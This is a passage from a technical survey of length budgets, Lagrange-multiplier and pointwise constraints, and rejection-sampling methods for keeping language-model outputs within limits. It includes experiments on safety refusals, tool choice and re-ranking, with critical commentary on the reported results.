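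The clipped cost removes the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer fits the budget, but the normalization problem remains in other groups. If four correct answers have 1,500, 1,500, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, the last one's normalized reward is −1.73 for every positive λ, so λ can turn the penalty on or off but can't adjust its size.

### The cap on λ and the bound on lost reward

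A large λ could make a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one. A correct answer of length L > B has a penalized reward of 1 − λ(L − B)/B, which is positive if λ is below B/(L − B). The worst case is the maximum length Lmax, so Liu and colleagues propose the cap

Λ = B/(Lmax − B)

With B = 2,000 and Lmax = 4,000, the cap is 1. At that value, a correct 4,000-token answer has a penalized reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer within the budget. Some experiments used lower caps than the formula gives, such as 0.3 or 0.15 instead of 0.6 for runs with B = 1,500.

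Clipping also changes which policy is best, so LACONIC may not find the best policy within the average budget. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward is at most B/Lmax. Let π* be the best policy within the average budget, π the policy that LACONIC converges to, R the expected reward and C the expected clipped cost. Since π maximizes R − λC,

R(π*) − λC(π*) ≤ R(π) − λC(π) ≤ R(π)

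The loss R(π*) − R(π) is therefore at most λC(π*). Among policies with an average length of B, the clipped cost is highest when a share B/Lmax of the answers has the maximum length and the rest are empty. This gives C = (Lmax − B)/Lmax, and multiplying by the cap gives B/Lmax.

For a budget of B = 2,000 and a maximum length of Lmax = 4,000, the bound is 0.5, which allows accuracy to be 50 percentage points below the best possible. Liu and colleagues call the bound conservative. It is informative only when the maximum length is many times the budget, and the cap then makes the penalty very weak.

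The proof assumes exact averages and an exact best policy at each step. It also assumes that the average length never rises as λ rises and that it changes continuously, but in the A/B example the policy jumped from one output to the other at λ = 2. The most questionable assumption is that the policy meets the budget when λ is at the cap. If every problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve, the budget is 2,000 and the cap is 1, a correct answer still has a penalized reward of 0.5, so the best policy solves every problem and averages 3,000 tokens. A policy that solved two-thirds of the problems and gave up immediately on the rest would meet the budget, but the cap stops LACONIC from raising λ enough to reach it, which protects accuracy but leaves the average over budget.

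### Results on DeepScaleR-1.5B

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model from 2025, on about 40,000 math problems with B = 2,000. They capped answers at about 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. The table's averages cover four math benchmarks, including AIME 2024, a hard competition for high school students. ThinkPrune, a 2025 method, shortens reasoning in several rounds.

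| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.06 | 5,176 | 38.75 | 8,140 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 48.40 | 3,484 | 29.58 | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56 | 3,904 | 22.02 | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.42 | 2,231 | 25.12 | 2,979 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 47.19 | 3,277 | 32.71 | 6,440 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71 | 2,819 | 35.00 | 4,598 |
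| LACONIC | 50.28 | 2,462 | 34.79 | 3,976 |

LACONIC used 52% fewer tokens than the base model. Its average accuracy fell by less than a point, but its AIME score fell by four points. GRPO alone shortened answers by a third, so some of the reduction probably comes from the training cap. L1-Max used slightly fewer tokens than LACONIC but scored almost five points lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1, because a user can change its budget in the prompt, while LACONIC has to be retrained for a new budget.

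LACONIC's answers averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH but 3,976 on AIME, almost twice the 2,000-token budget. The budget applies to the average over the training problems, and AIME problems are harder. If 80% of training answers have 1,500 tokens and 20% have 4,000, the average is 2,000, but a test with only the harder problems would average at least 4,000. The gap is wider because answers are capped at about 4,000 tokens in training and the cap is higher in testing. An answer that would run to 10,000 tokens therefore counts as about 4,000 in training but as 10,000 in testing.

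A lower budget still shortens outputs. Reducing B from 2,000 to 1,000 cut the average over the four benchmarks from 2,462 tokens to 1,643, and accuracy fell to 47.05%. However, the test average exceeded the budget at all four settings tried.

Learning the weight helped. With B = 1,000, a fixed λ of 0.01 gave 45.58% accuracy with 2,897 tokens, and a fixed λ of 0.05 gave 41.53% with 1,528. The learned multiplier was more accurate than both and used only slightly more tokens than λ = 0.05, so a fixed weight between the two would probably not have matched it. With B = 1,500, changing the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 made little difference, with accuracy staying between 47.6% and 48.3% and token use between 2,055 and 2,123. Dhillon and colleagues, by contrast, had found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

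### Choosing which tokens to cut

LACONIC applies the same penalty to every token above the budget, regardless of the problem's difficulty. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) penalizes extra tokens heavily on easy problems and lightly on hard ones. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) train a model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning, each with a hard token cap. The model was more accurate with no reasoning or short reasoning than with long reasoning, which suggests that it reserved long reasoning for harder problems.

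Chen and colleagues try to identify redundant steps within an answer. They use one model in three roles. The first solves the problem, the second divides the solution into pieces, and the third rates each piece's importance from 1 to 5. A piece of s tokens with rating w adds (5 − w)s to the weighted length, so pieces rated 5 add nothing. For a correct answer, the reward is

1 + 0.1 × (1 − weighted length / length of the longest correct answer in the group)

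Suppose an answer has 300 tokens rated 5 and 200 rated 1, and the longest correct answer has 1,000 tokens. The weighted length is 800, so the reward is 1.02. Removing the 200 low-rated tokens would raise it to 1.1. Chen and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.1 as a Lagrange multiplier, but it is a fixed penalty because it never changes in response to a budget.

All three roles receive the same reward, which gives the rating role an incentive to call every piece essential. During training, the ratings rose and the penalty fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant text, but inflated ratings could have contributed. The answers did become shorter. On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 76.09% accuracy with 3,944 tokens. GRPO alone averaged 74.42% with 5,877 tokens, and Arora and Zanette's penalty averaged 73.07% with 4,436. The accuracy gain over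 GRPO disappeared for Qwen3-8B, and the smallest model was slightly less accurate than with GRPO alone.

### Agents that adapt to a stated budget

An *agent* works on a task over many turns, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results. It has to divide one budget among all its turns. Lamb and colleagues trained 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a benchmark of requests that agents carry out in simulated apps. They set budgets on turns, tokens or calls to the apps, and trained a separate model for each kind of budget. They also trained agents with turn budgets in BabyAI, a text-based grid world. Each training task came with one of several budgets, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

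Stating the budget was not enough. With 36 turns, the untrained 9B model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within the budget, and the untrained 4B model only 19%. Lamb and colleagues then compared rewards that treat overspending differently. The last column takes the share of tasks each method completed within the budget and gives its average gap, in percentage points, to the best method at each budget.

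| Reward | Treatment of an attempt that exceeds the budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned penalty for exceeding the budget, plus one that grows with the excess | 2.92 |
| Gate | Reward of 0, even if the task succeeds | 3.33 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Smooth penalty that grows with the excess | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | Reward of −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned penalty for exceeding the budget | 7.46 |
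| Trunc | The program stops the attempt at the budget | 7.56 |

Dual and Rate learn a separate penalty for each training budget. With a single constraint across all budgets, an agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under generous ones. Rate's penalty depends on how often the agent exceeds the budget, so it resembles a multiplier for a chance constraint.

Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the budget, but Gate lets training attempts continue past the limit, and the model learns from them. Trunc adapts the approach of *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which used truncation as the only length penalty for single answers. With an improved training algorithm, *DLER* cut output length by more than 70%, and it argued that earlier losses in accuracy came from poor optimization rather than from the simple penalty.

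Gate-Neg generally kept the most attempts within the budget, but it completed fewer tasks than Gate. It scores a failure within the budget above a success over the budget, which may make the agent too cautious near the limit. The small difference between Dual and Gate may not be meaningful, because the comparison used only one random seed per setting, the same for all methods.

The trained agents changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn with either budget. The better methods kept much of their advantage with budgets not used in training, on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark for personal assistants.

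None of the rewards kept every attempt within its budget, so a developer who needs a hard limit still has to stop the agent when the budget runs out. The completion rates above already include only tasks finished within budget.

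## Thresholds on every training example

Lamb and colleagues learned a separate penalty for each budget. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the same idea to individual training examples. Each example has to meet the threshold by itself and has its own Lagrange multiplier.

They call such a requirement a *pointwise constraint*. It applies to a prompt–response pair already in the training data, whereas a per-output constraint applies to text the model generates. Rectified Policy Optimization also sets a limit for each prompt–response pair, but it scores the model's own responses and uses one shared penalty weight.

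### The trouble with a shared multiplier

Suppose the threshold is 0 and there are two training examples. The easy one has a cost of 1, and lowering its cost by one point adds 0.2 to the training loss. The hard one has a cost of 4, and lowering its cost by one point adds 3 to the loss. Lowering the easy example's cost to −4 meets an average constraint with the smallest increase in loss, which is 1, but leaves the hard example's cost at 4.

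Raising a shared multiplier doesn't solve the problem. At any value between 0.2 and 3, training keeps lowering the easy example's cost but not the hard one's. Above 3, it lowers both, but the multiplier is more than 15 times as large as the easy example needs. Separate multipliers can be 0.2 for the easy example and 3 for the hard one. Meeting both thresholds then adds 0.2 + 12 = 12.2 to the loss.

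With N examples, the training loss becomes

f(θ) + (1/N) Σᵢ λᵢ(cᵢ − d)

where f is the average loss for the main task, θ the model's parameters, cᵢ the cost of example i and d the threshold. An average constraint is the special case in which every λᵢ is the same. Otherwise, λᵢ rises while example i is over the threshold and falls while it is under, so training gradually shifts its effort to the hard examples. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, trained a small classifier this way. Points near the boundary between the two classes ended with large multipliers, and points far from it had multipliers near zero.

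Rare examples also tend to get larger multipliers. If two groups of examples need the same total weight but one group is ten times smaller, each example in the smaller group needs a multiplier ten times as large. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a model trained to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding problem. Most of the problems came from the MBPP benchmark and a minority from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, pointwise constraints with capped multipliers raised accuracy by 10.0% on HumanEval and lowered it by 0.7% on MBPP.

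### The squared term

Hounie and colleagues add a squared term to each penalty, which gives an *augmented Lagrangian*. Let vᵢ = cᵢ − d be the amount by which example i exceeds the threshold. Its penalty is

λᵢvᵢ + αvᵢ² if vᵢ ≥ −λᵢ/(2α), and −λᵢ²/(4α) otherwise

where α sets the strength of the squared term. The second case is a constant, so once an example is far enough below the threshold, lowering its cost further earns nothing. The multiplier update is

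λᵢ ← λᵢ + η·max(vᵢ, −λᵢ/(2α))

In the re-ranking task, for example, a model scores passages by how well they answer a query, and the correct passage must score at least 3 points above each wrong one. Suppose the correct passage scores 5 and a wrong one scores 4. The lead is 1, which is 2 points short, so v = 2. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 + 2² = 5. At this shortfall, the loss rises at a rate of 4.5 per point, compared with 0.5 without the squared term. With η = 0.1, λ then rises to 0.7.

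If the lead were 10 points, v would be −7, the penalty would be constant at −0.0625, and λ would fall to 0.475. A lead of 20 points would give the same penalty, so increasing the lead on an easy example indefinitely can't make up for a hard one.

The squared term also removes the ties that make ordinary multipliers oscillate. In the earlier A/B example, where p is the probability of the output that violates the limit, the objective at λ = 2 was 1.4 for every p. With the squared term it becomes 1.4 − α(p − 0.2)² near the limit, which is highest at the desired 20%. *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that the squared term removes the duality gap for average constraints even when the problem is not convex in the model's parameters, if the losses are continuous and a few other conditions hold. In a test on a classifier that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, flipping the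 recorded gender changed 7.6% of the final model's predictions with ordinary multipliers and 1.5% with the augmented version.

Hounie and colleagues prove a similar result for a relaxed version of their pointwise problem. These results apply to the exact best model for given multipliers, but their training takes one gradient step between multiplier updates.

The squared term helped in practice. On re-ranking, changing the multiplier step size from 1 to 0.001 reduced the ordinary method's ranking score from 0.711 to 0.488. The augmented method scored between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

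How much the separate multipliers contributed is less clear. The ranking score was almost the same at α = 1,000 as at α = 1. Training made ten passes through the data with a step size of 0.1, so a multiplier that started at zero would end at about v for an example with a constant excess v. At α = 1,000, the squared term's push would be 2,000v, so the multiplier would barely matter. A fixed squared penalty on each example's excess might therefore have done nearly as well, but the baselines don't include one. Ramirez and colleagues tested such a penalty on image classification, where it reached 87–88% accuracy, compared with 92–93% for separate multipliers.

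### Raising a threshold at a price

Some examples are mislabeled or have requirements that the model can't meet. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training raise the threshold for example i by uᵢ, so the constraint becomes cᵢ ≤ d + uᵢ. Each increase has a penalty of βuᵢ², and they add the average penalty to the training loss.

Training raises a threshold until the next small increase would cost as much as it saves on the main task. The saving per unit is λᵢ and the cost per unit is 2βuᵢ, so the best relaxation is

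uᵢ = λᵢ/(2β)

With β = 10, an example with a multiplier of 1 gets a relaxation of 0.05, and one with a multiplier of 10 gets 0.5. Most examples therefore keep nearly the original threshold, while outliers get a looser one. A larger β makes the thresholds stricter.

The relaxation also resolves conflicts between requirements. Suppose the same input appears twice, and its score must be at least 3 in one example and at most 1 in the other. No model can satisfy both requirements, so without relaxation at least one multiplier would grow forever. If the score doesn't affect the main task, the compromise with the smallest penalty is a score of 2, which relaxes each requirement by 1. Both multipliers then settle at 2β.

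For an example at or over its threshold, the relaxed update is

λᵢ ← λᵢ + η(βvᵢ − λᵢ/2)/(α + β)

The λᵢ/2 term stops the growth. The study's appendix prints λᵢ/(2β) in its place, which disagrees with its own derivation unless β is 1.

Ramirez and colleagues trained a network without relaxation to predict people's ages from photographs. The permitted error was zero, although some photographs appeared more than once with different ages. The largest squared error on the training data was 0.87, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.30 for training that allowed relaxation with a suitable penalty.

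Capping the multipliers has a similar effect. Boero and colleagues prove in *Everywhere Learning* that a cap of γ is equivalent to relaxing the thresholds with a fixed penalty of γ per unit of relaxation. Examples whose multipliers would stay below γ get no relaxation.

Neither kind of relaxation can distinguish a mislabeled example from a valid one that is hard to satisfy. If the model has difficulty refusing a dangerous prompt, the threshold for that prompt will rise as readily as the threshold for a mislabeled example.

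### Safety refusals, tool choice and re-ranking

Hounie and colleagues tested pointwise constraints on three tasks, using models with at most 7 billion parameters.

In the safety task, the researchers started with Llama-7B, already fine-tuned on 1,000 long answers to ordinary instructions. Training had to make a standard refusal likely after each harmful prompt and unlikely after each ordinary one, while keeping the KL divergence from the starting model small on ordinary instructions. About 12,000 harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with human safety labels. These prompts covered violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and the researchers kept only examples on which every annotator agreed. The outside baseline was SafeDPO, a version of direct preference optimization for safety.

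In the tool-choice task, a model with access to software tools must call one, ask the user for missing information or say that it can't help. Answering directly counts as a hallucination. The constraints set a minimum probability for the correct response and a maximum for a wrong one, and the objective again keeps the model close to the original. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and xLAM-2-1b-fc-r, and compared the results with DPO and three related methods (SimPO, CPO and Cal-DPO).

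In the re-ranking task, ModernBERT-base scores passages instead of generating text. For each of about 50,000 queries, it has to rank the correct passage ahead of nine wrong ones. Once it meets that constraint, it should favor short passages, which would save tokens if another model later read them. The baselines were three rankers trained only for relevance.

Separate multipliers added no noticeable training time. A pass through the re-ranking data took 910 seconds with pointwise constraints and 939 with an average constraint.

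### The worst 5%

To measure large violations, the study uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the average excess over the threshold among the worst 5% of test examples. If the five worst of 100 examples exceed the threshold by 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, the CVaR is 5. Unlike the violation rate, CVaR depends on how large the violations are. In the table, lower is better for both measures.

| Task and measure | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
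|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, CVaR | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Re-ranking, objective | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Tool choice, CVaR | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tool choice, objective | 8.16 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Safety, CVaR | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Safety, objective | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Pointwise constraints had the lowest CVaR in every task. It was still above zero each time, so some test examples remained over the threshold.

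Hounie and colleagues also say that pointwise constraints achieved a better average objective than average constraints in all three tasks. Their figures for tool choice show the reverse, 7 against 7.5, but with reported uncertainties of 1 and 0.5, the result is closer to a tie.

Pointwise constraints are stricter than an average constraint with the same threshold, so they can't explain the better objectives in the other two tasks. The improvement must come from different thresholds or from better optimization. In re-ranking, the average constraint required a mean lead of at least 50 to 100 points, while the pointwise constraints required a lead of 1 or 3 on each example.

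The re-ranking scores also exaggerate the difference in CVaR. Only the order of the passages matters. If a model multiplies all its scores by ten, the ranking stays the same but its mistakes look about ten times as large. An average constraint encourages this, because bigger leads on easy queries offset failures on hard ones. At the strictest setting of the average constraint, the typical test example was 155 points inside the limit, while the worst 5% exceeded it by 145 on average.

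The *mean reciprocal rank* avoids this problem. It gives each query a score of 1 if the correct passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. The best average-constrained model scored 0.638. The pointwise model with a required lead of 3 scored 0.743, about the same as a ranker trained on the same data only for relevance (0.740). With a required lead of 1, the pointwise model scored 0.727, and its top three passages were 16% shorter than those of the relevance-only ranker.

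The study's claim that larger fixed penalties leave large violations mostly unchanged is too strong. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced CVaR from 224 to 21. But the length objective rose from 2.4 to 81, and the mean reciprocal rank reached only 0.619.

### Refusals and tool choices

For the safety task, the researchers sampled replies to harmful prompts they had held out of training and counted how many began with a standard refusal phrase. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated replies to a separate set of prompts as harmful or harmless. To measure helpfulness, the researchers used GPT-5.1 to compare the trained model's replies to ordinary instructions with the starting model's, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no loss of helpfulness.

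| Training | Refusals (%) | Harmless replies (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 74.7 | 78.6 | 15.7 |
| Average constraint, middle threshold | 70.0 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Average constraint, strictest threshold | 100.0 | 96.4 | 41.2 |
| Pointwise constraints | 99.8 | 96.6 | 45.0 |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 46.8 |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0 | 45.8 | 49.9 |

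The pointwise model and the strictest average-constrained model were almost equally safe, but the pointwise model lost only 5 points of helpfulness, while the average-constrained model lost 9. Pointwise constraints may also be more reliable, since in another set of results the harmless rate was 96 ± 2% for the pointwise model and 78 ± 30% for the average-constrained one. Hounie and colleagues attribute the difference in helpfulness to a much larger KL divergence under the average constraint, but their figures for that divergence conflict. It is 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, where the pointwise model has 0.15.

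Relaxation recovered helpfulness but greatly reduced safety. At β = 5, the model was almost as helpful as at the start but refused only 21% of harmful prompts. At β = 20, the relaxed model beat the middle average-constrained model on refusals and helpfulness, but fewer of its replies were harmless.

On tool choice, pointwise constraints made Llama's performance more even across actions. F1 combines how often the model's choice of an action is right with how often it chooses that action when it should. With the average constraint, F1 was 87.1 for saying that it couldn't help and 60.2 for asking a follow-up question. With pointwise constraints, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. The average F1 over the three correct actions rose from 74.8 to 78.5, although CPO reached 80.1. Hallucinations fell from 52.3% in the original model to 0.5% with the average constraint and 0.2% with pointwise constraints.

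### New prompts and sampled text

The safety constraint applies to the average log-probability per token of a fixed refusal, and one of the thresholds tried was −0.24. A ten-token refusal at that threshold has a total probability of e⁻²·⁴, or about 9%. The other 91% could go to differently worded refusals or to harmful answers, and the constraint doesn't distinguish between them. In the refusal test, a reply that apologizes and then gives the harmful information still counts as a refusal. The tool-choice test compares the probabilities of four prepared responses, so it doesn't check generated text.

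A model that meets the threshold on every training example can still violate it on new ones. Boero and colleagues give a simple case in which a model chooses a number θ that should be as close to 1 as possible but no larger than any x drawn between 0 and 1. The best choice on the training data is the smallest training x. With 99 training examples, a new x has a 1 in 100 chance of being smaller than all of them, so the violation rate on new data averages 1% even though it is zero in training. Their theorems bound this rate for large enough datasets, but only when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

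Hounie and colleagues report two cases in which the improvement on training examples didn't extend to test examples. When they trained Llama-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, pointwise constraints changed the costs on training examples but left test costs almost identical, which led them to build the filtered BeaverTails set. On another dataset of preferred and rejected answers, pointwise constraints ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than SimPO, but both ranked the same number of test pairs correctly.

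## Sampling, rejecting and revising until an output passes

A program can catch violations on new prompts by measuring each finished text before anyone reads it. In *rejection sampling*, the program generates a text, computes its cost, and returns the text if it passes. Otherwise, it tries again. Every text it returns meets the per-output constraint, whichever model generated it.

### How many tries it takes

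Let p be the probability that a draft for prompt x passes, and let y be one of the passing texts. The program returns y on the third try, for example, if the first two drafts fail and the third is y. Adding up the probabilities for every possible try gives

π₀(y | x) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π₀(y | x)/p

Rejection sampling draws from the model's own distribution conditioned on passing. If the model is three times as likely to write one passing summary as another, rejection sampling is three times as likely to return it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold distribution. It has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of all the distributions that never violate the limit. That divergence is log(1/p), where p is the probability that an output from the original model passes.

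If each try passes with probability p, the average number of tries needed is 1/p, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no fixed number of tries guarantees a passing text. If the program stops after N tries, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.05, the average is 20 tries, and the chance that 50 tries all fail is about 7.7%. It takes 270 tries to bring that chance below one in a million.

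These figures apply to one prompt, and an average over prompts can be misleading. Suppose half of all prompts have a pass probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.002. On the harder half, 50 attempts in a row fail 90% of the time, so the program fails on about 45% of all requests. If every prompt had the average pass probability of about 0.25, 50 failures in a row would almost never happen.

### Refusals and fallback texts

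Any cap on the number of tries leaves some requests without a passing draft. To keep the guarantee, the program then has to refuse or return a fallback text that the developer knows will pass.

*LATTS* (2025), a method that samples and rejects individual reasoning steps, lists four options for when every candidate fails. The program can stop with a default answer such as "I don't know", keep the best-scoring rejected candidate, go back one step, or start over. Going back or starting over only adds more tries, which *LATTS* also caps. Keeping a rejected candidate breaks the limit, so only a default answer that itself passes can preserve a strict guarantee.

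Whether there is a default output that passes depends on the cost. "I don't know" meets a 100-word limit but answers none of the questions in a question-answering test. The full article might answer all of them but would exceed the limit. If the developer has no text that meets both thresholds, the program can only report an error.

A developer can also build the refusal into the distribution, as Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) do in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. They limit false claims by sampling only texts whose confidence score exceeds a cutoff, which they choose from data. To make sure that something always passes, they mix the model with a fixed refusal that has a small probability β and the highest possible score. After filtering, the share of refusals is

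β / (β + (1 − β)p)

With β = 0.01, the system refuses 2% of the time when p is 0.5 and 17% of the time when p is 0.05. The average number of draws from the mixture is at most 1/β, which is 100 here. A system that always refused would have a violation rate of zero, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

### Training a model that passes more often

When p is small, most of the computation goes into rejected drafts. Training can raise p but can't make violations impossible, so the program still needs the final check. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient language model can match the gold distribution in every case. In their construction, the original model writes a hard puzzle and a proposed solution, and the filter keeps only outputs with correct solutions. A model that matched the gold distribution would never write an unsolvable puzzle, so it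 would need a fast way to tell which puzzles have solutions.

Their method, GUARD, therefore combines training with rejection. It first trains a *proposal model* to approximate the gold distribution, then rejects the proposal's failures. Let g be the gold distribution, q the proposal model and q′ the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns. Then

KL(g ‖ q) = KL(g ‖ q′) + log(1/acceptance rate)

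The first term on the right measures how far the returned texts are from the gold distribution, and the second grows with the number of tries. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both. If the left side is 1, the acceptance rate is at least 37%. The returned texts follow the gold distribution exactly at that minimum, and their divergence from it is close to 1 when the rate is near 100%.

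The simplest way to train the proposal is to collect passing drafts from the original model and fine-tune on them, but this is slow when few drafts pass. In one experiment, 800,000 drafts would yield only about 1,800 examples. GUARD instead samples from the proposal itself, whose drafts pass more often as training continues. Kim and colleagues got the best results when they began by prompting for passing text.

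GUARD was tested on two filters that the original models rarely passed. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of tries from 435 to 2.4. In the second, a version of GPT-2 had to complete a story with a negative opening so that the final sentence scored above 0.98 on a classifier of positive sentiment. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306. If every story had the average acceptance rate, all 50 out of 50 tries would fail 78% of the time with the original model but less than once in 80 million times with GUARD.

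Prompting the model to include the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate without training, but it made the accepted texts more alike. Their average similarity was 0.488, compared with 0.365 for the gold distribution and 0.372 for GUARD after training. The prompted model also tended to use the word near the start of the text.

### Ruling out bad continuations early

GUARD's filter only needs to check complete texts. A program that can also detect when a partial text has no valid ending can avoid many failures without training.

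*Adaptive rejection sampling* removes each failed text from later draws. This helps little when the outputs are long, because any one text has a tiny probability. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) removes many more texts after each draw. It goes through the sampled text token by token and finds every next token that would have made a valid ending impossible. It stores these continuations in a tree and subtracts their probability from later draws.

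In one example, valid outputs are sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1, and the model generates "0++". Ruling out only texts that begin with "0++" removes about 9% of the model's probability. CARS also rules out every text that begins with a plus sign or a digit other than 0 or 1, and every invalid continuation of "0" and "0+". Together these make up more than 60% of the probability.

CARS removes only invalid texts and rejects any invalid ones that remain, so its outputs follow the gold distribution exactly. A token mask can distort this distribution. In the earlier example with opening tokens A and B, a mask picked A half the time, although only about 1% of the model's valid texts began with A. CARS discards a failed text and starts again from the first token, so about 1% of the texts it accepts begin with A. As the tree fills up, CARS also starts fewer of its attempts with A.

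To produce 100 valid XML files for software testing, CARS needed 440 generations. A simpler version that ruled out only invalid first tokens needed 893, and plain rejection didn't finish within 2,000. For 100 valid molecules, CARS needed 183 samples on average and plain rejection needed 793. In translating questions into database queries, CARS reduced the average number of samples per query from 2.06 to 1.11. Its queries returned the right result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a token mask, so the mask's distortion reduced accuracy.

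These savings depend on detecting failure early. Parys and colleagues explain that CARS works poorly when a violation appears only after many unconstrained tokens, because each failure then rules out very little. A 100-word limit has this problem, since any first 100 words are allowed and each draft that exceeds the limit can do so with different text. A minimum question-answering score is worse, because a later sentence can usually still supply the missing answers. Without a check on partial text, CARS removes only one failed text at a time.

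CARS also requires a list of which next tokens are allowed, out of a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000. Programs can compute this list quickly for a grammar but not for an arbitrary test. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, present a method that checks only the tokens it draws from the model. If a token fails the test, the method removes it and draws from the rest. The chosen token has the same distribution as under a mask, but the method typically makes only two or three checks.

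Rejecting tokens this way also distorts the distribution of whole texts as a mask does. To correct this, the method estimates Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. A low Z suggests that the text is heading toward a dead end. After accepting a token, the method continues drawing until it finds another allowed one, which may be the same token again. If n is the total number of rejections and ψ the probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, the estimate is

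(1 − ψ)/(n + 1)

Suppose one forbidden token has a probability of 0.6, so Z is 0.4. In 60% of cases, the method draws the forbidden token first, and the estimate is 0.4/2 = 0.2. In 24%, it draws the forbidden token only after the first acceptance, and the estimate is 0.5. In the other 16%, it never draws the forbidden token, and the estimate is 1. The average estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.4, which equals Z.

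The program writes several texts in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by these estimates. From time to time it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones, a procedure called *sequential Monte Carlo*. The proportions approach the gold distribution as the number of parallel texts grows.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B models. For database queries and planning goals, an output had to be correct as well as valid. For the other two tasks, it only had to meet the specification.

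| Task | One ordinary draft | Ten drafts, failures discarded | Token rejection | Token rejection with five weighted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 60.0 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| JSON documents | 68.3 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

On text patterns, token rejection took 0.13 seconds per output, about 50 times faster than a mask that checked the whole vocabulary. Weighting helped most on planning goals, where the check on partial text could miss dead ends. The method still needs a check that works on partial text. If a harm classifier works only on complete replies, the method never rejects a token and reduces to generating several replies and discarding the failures.

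### How well prompts control length

Before sampling many drafts, a developer can try to raise p by stating the limit in the prompt. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to summarize a letter to Amazon's shareholders at exact lengths ranging from 20 to 5,000 words. With a plain instruction, the average error ranged from 3.7% of the target for Llama 3.1 70B to 32.8% for Mistral Large. The models tended to write too much when the target was short.

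Asking the models to number each word as they drafted reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error from 14.1% to 8.8% but increased the errors of Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large. In a separate test on story writing, instructions to plan and count made five of the six models less accurate.

A stated maximum can also act as a target. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models contested questions under various word caps. Every model wrote more under a 1,000-word cap than with no length instruction.

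These errors occur partly because models are poor at measuring their own output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small models to estimate the length of summaries they had written, and the errors grew with the length of the text. The paper's remedy is a program that pauses generation after each sentence and inserts the number of words, tokens or sentences so far, so that the model has the count in its context when it continues.

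On summaries of government reports, this *dynamic length feedback* raised the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs within ten words of the target length from 6.1% to 47.5%. The average error fell from 61 words to 21, and a quality score from another model barely changed. A program that rejected every summary outside this range would need about 2 tries on average instead of about 17, if all reports were equally difficult.

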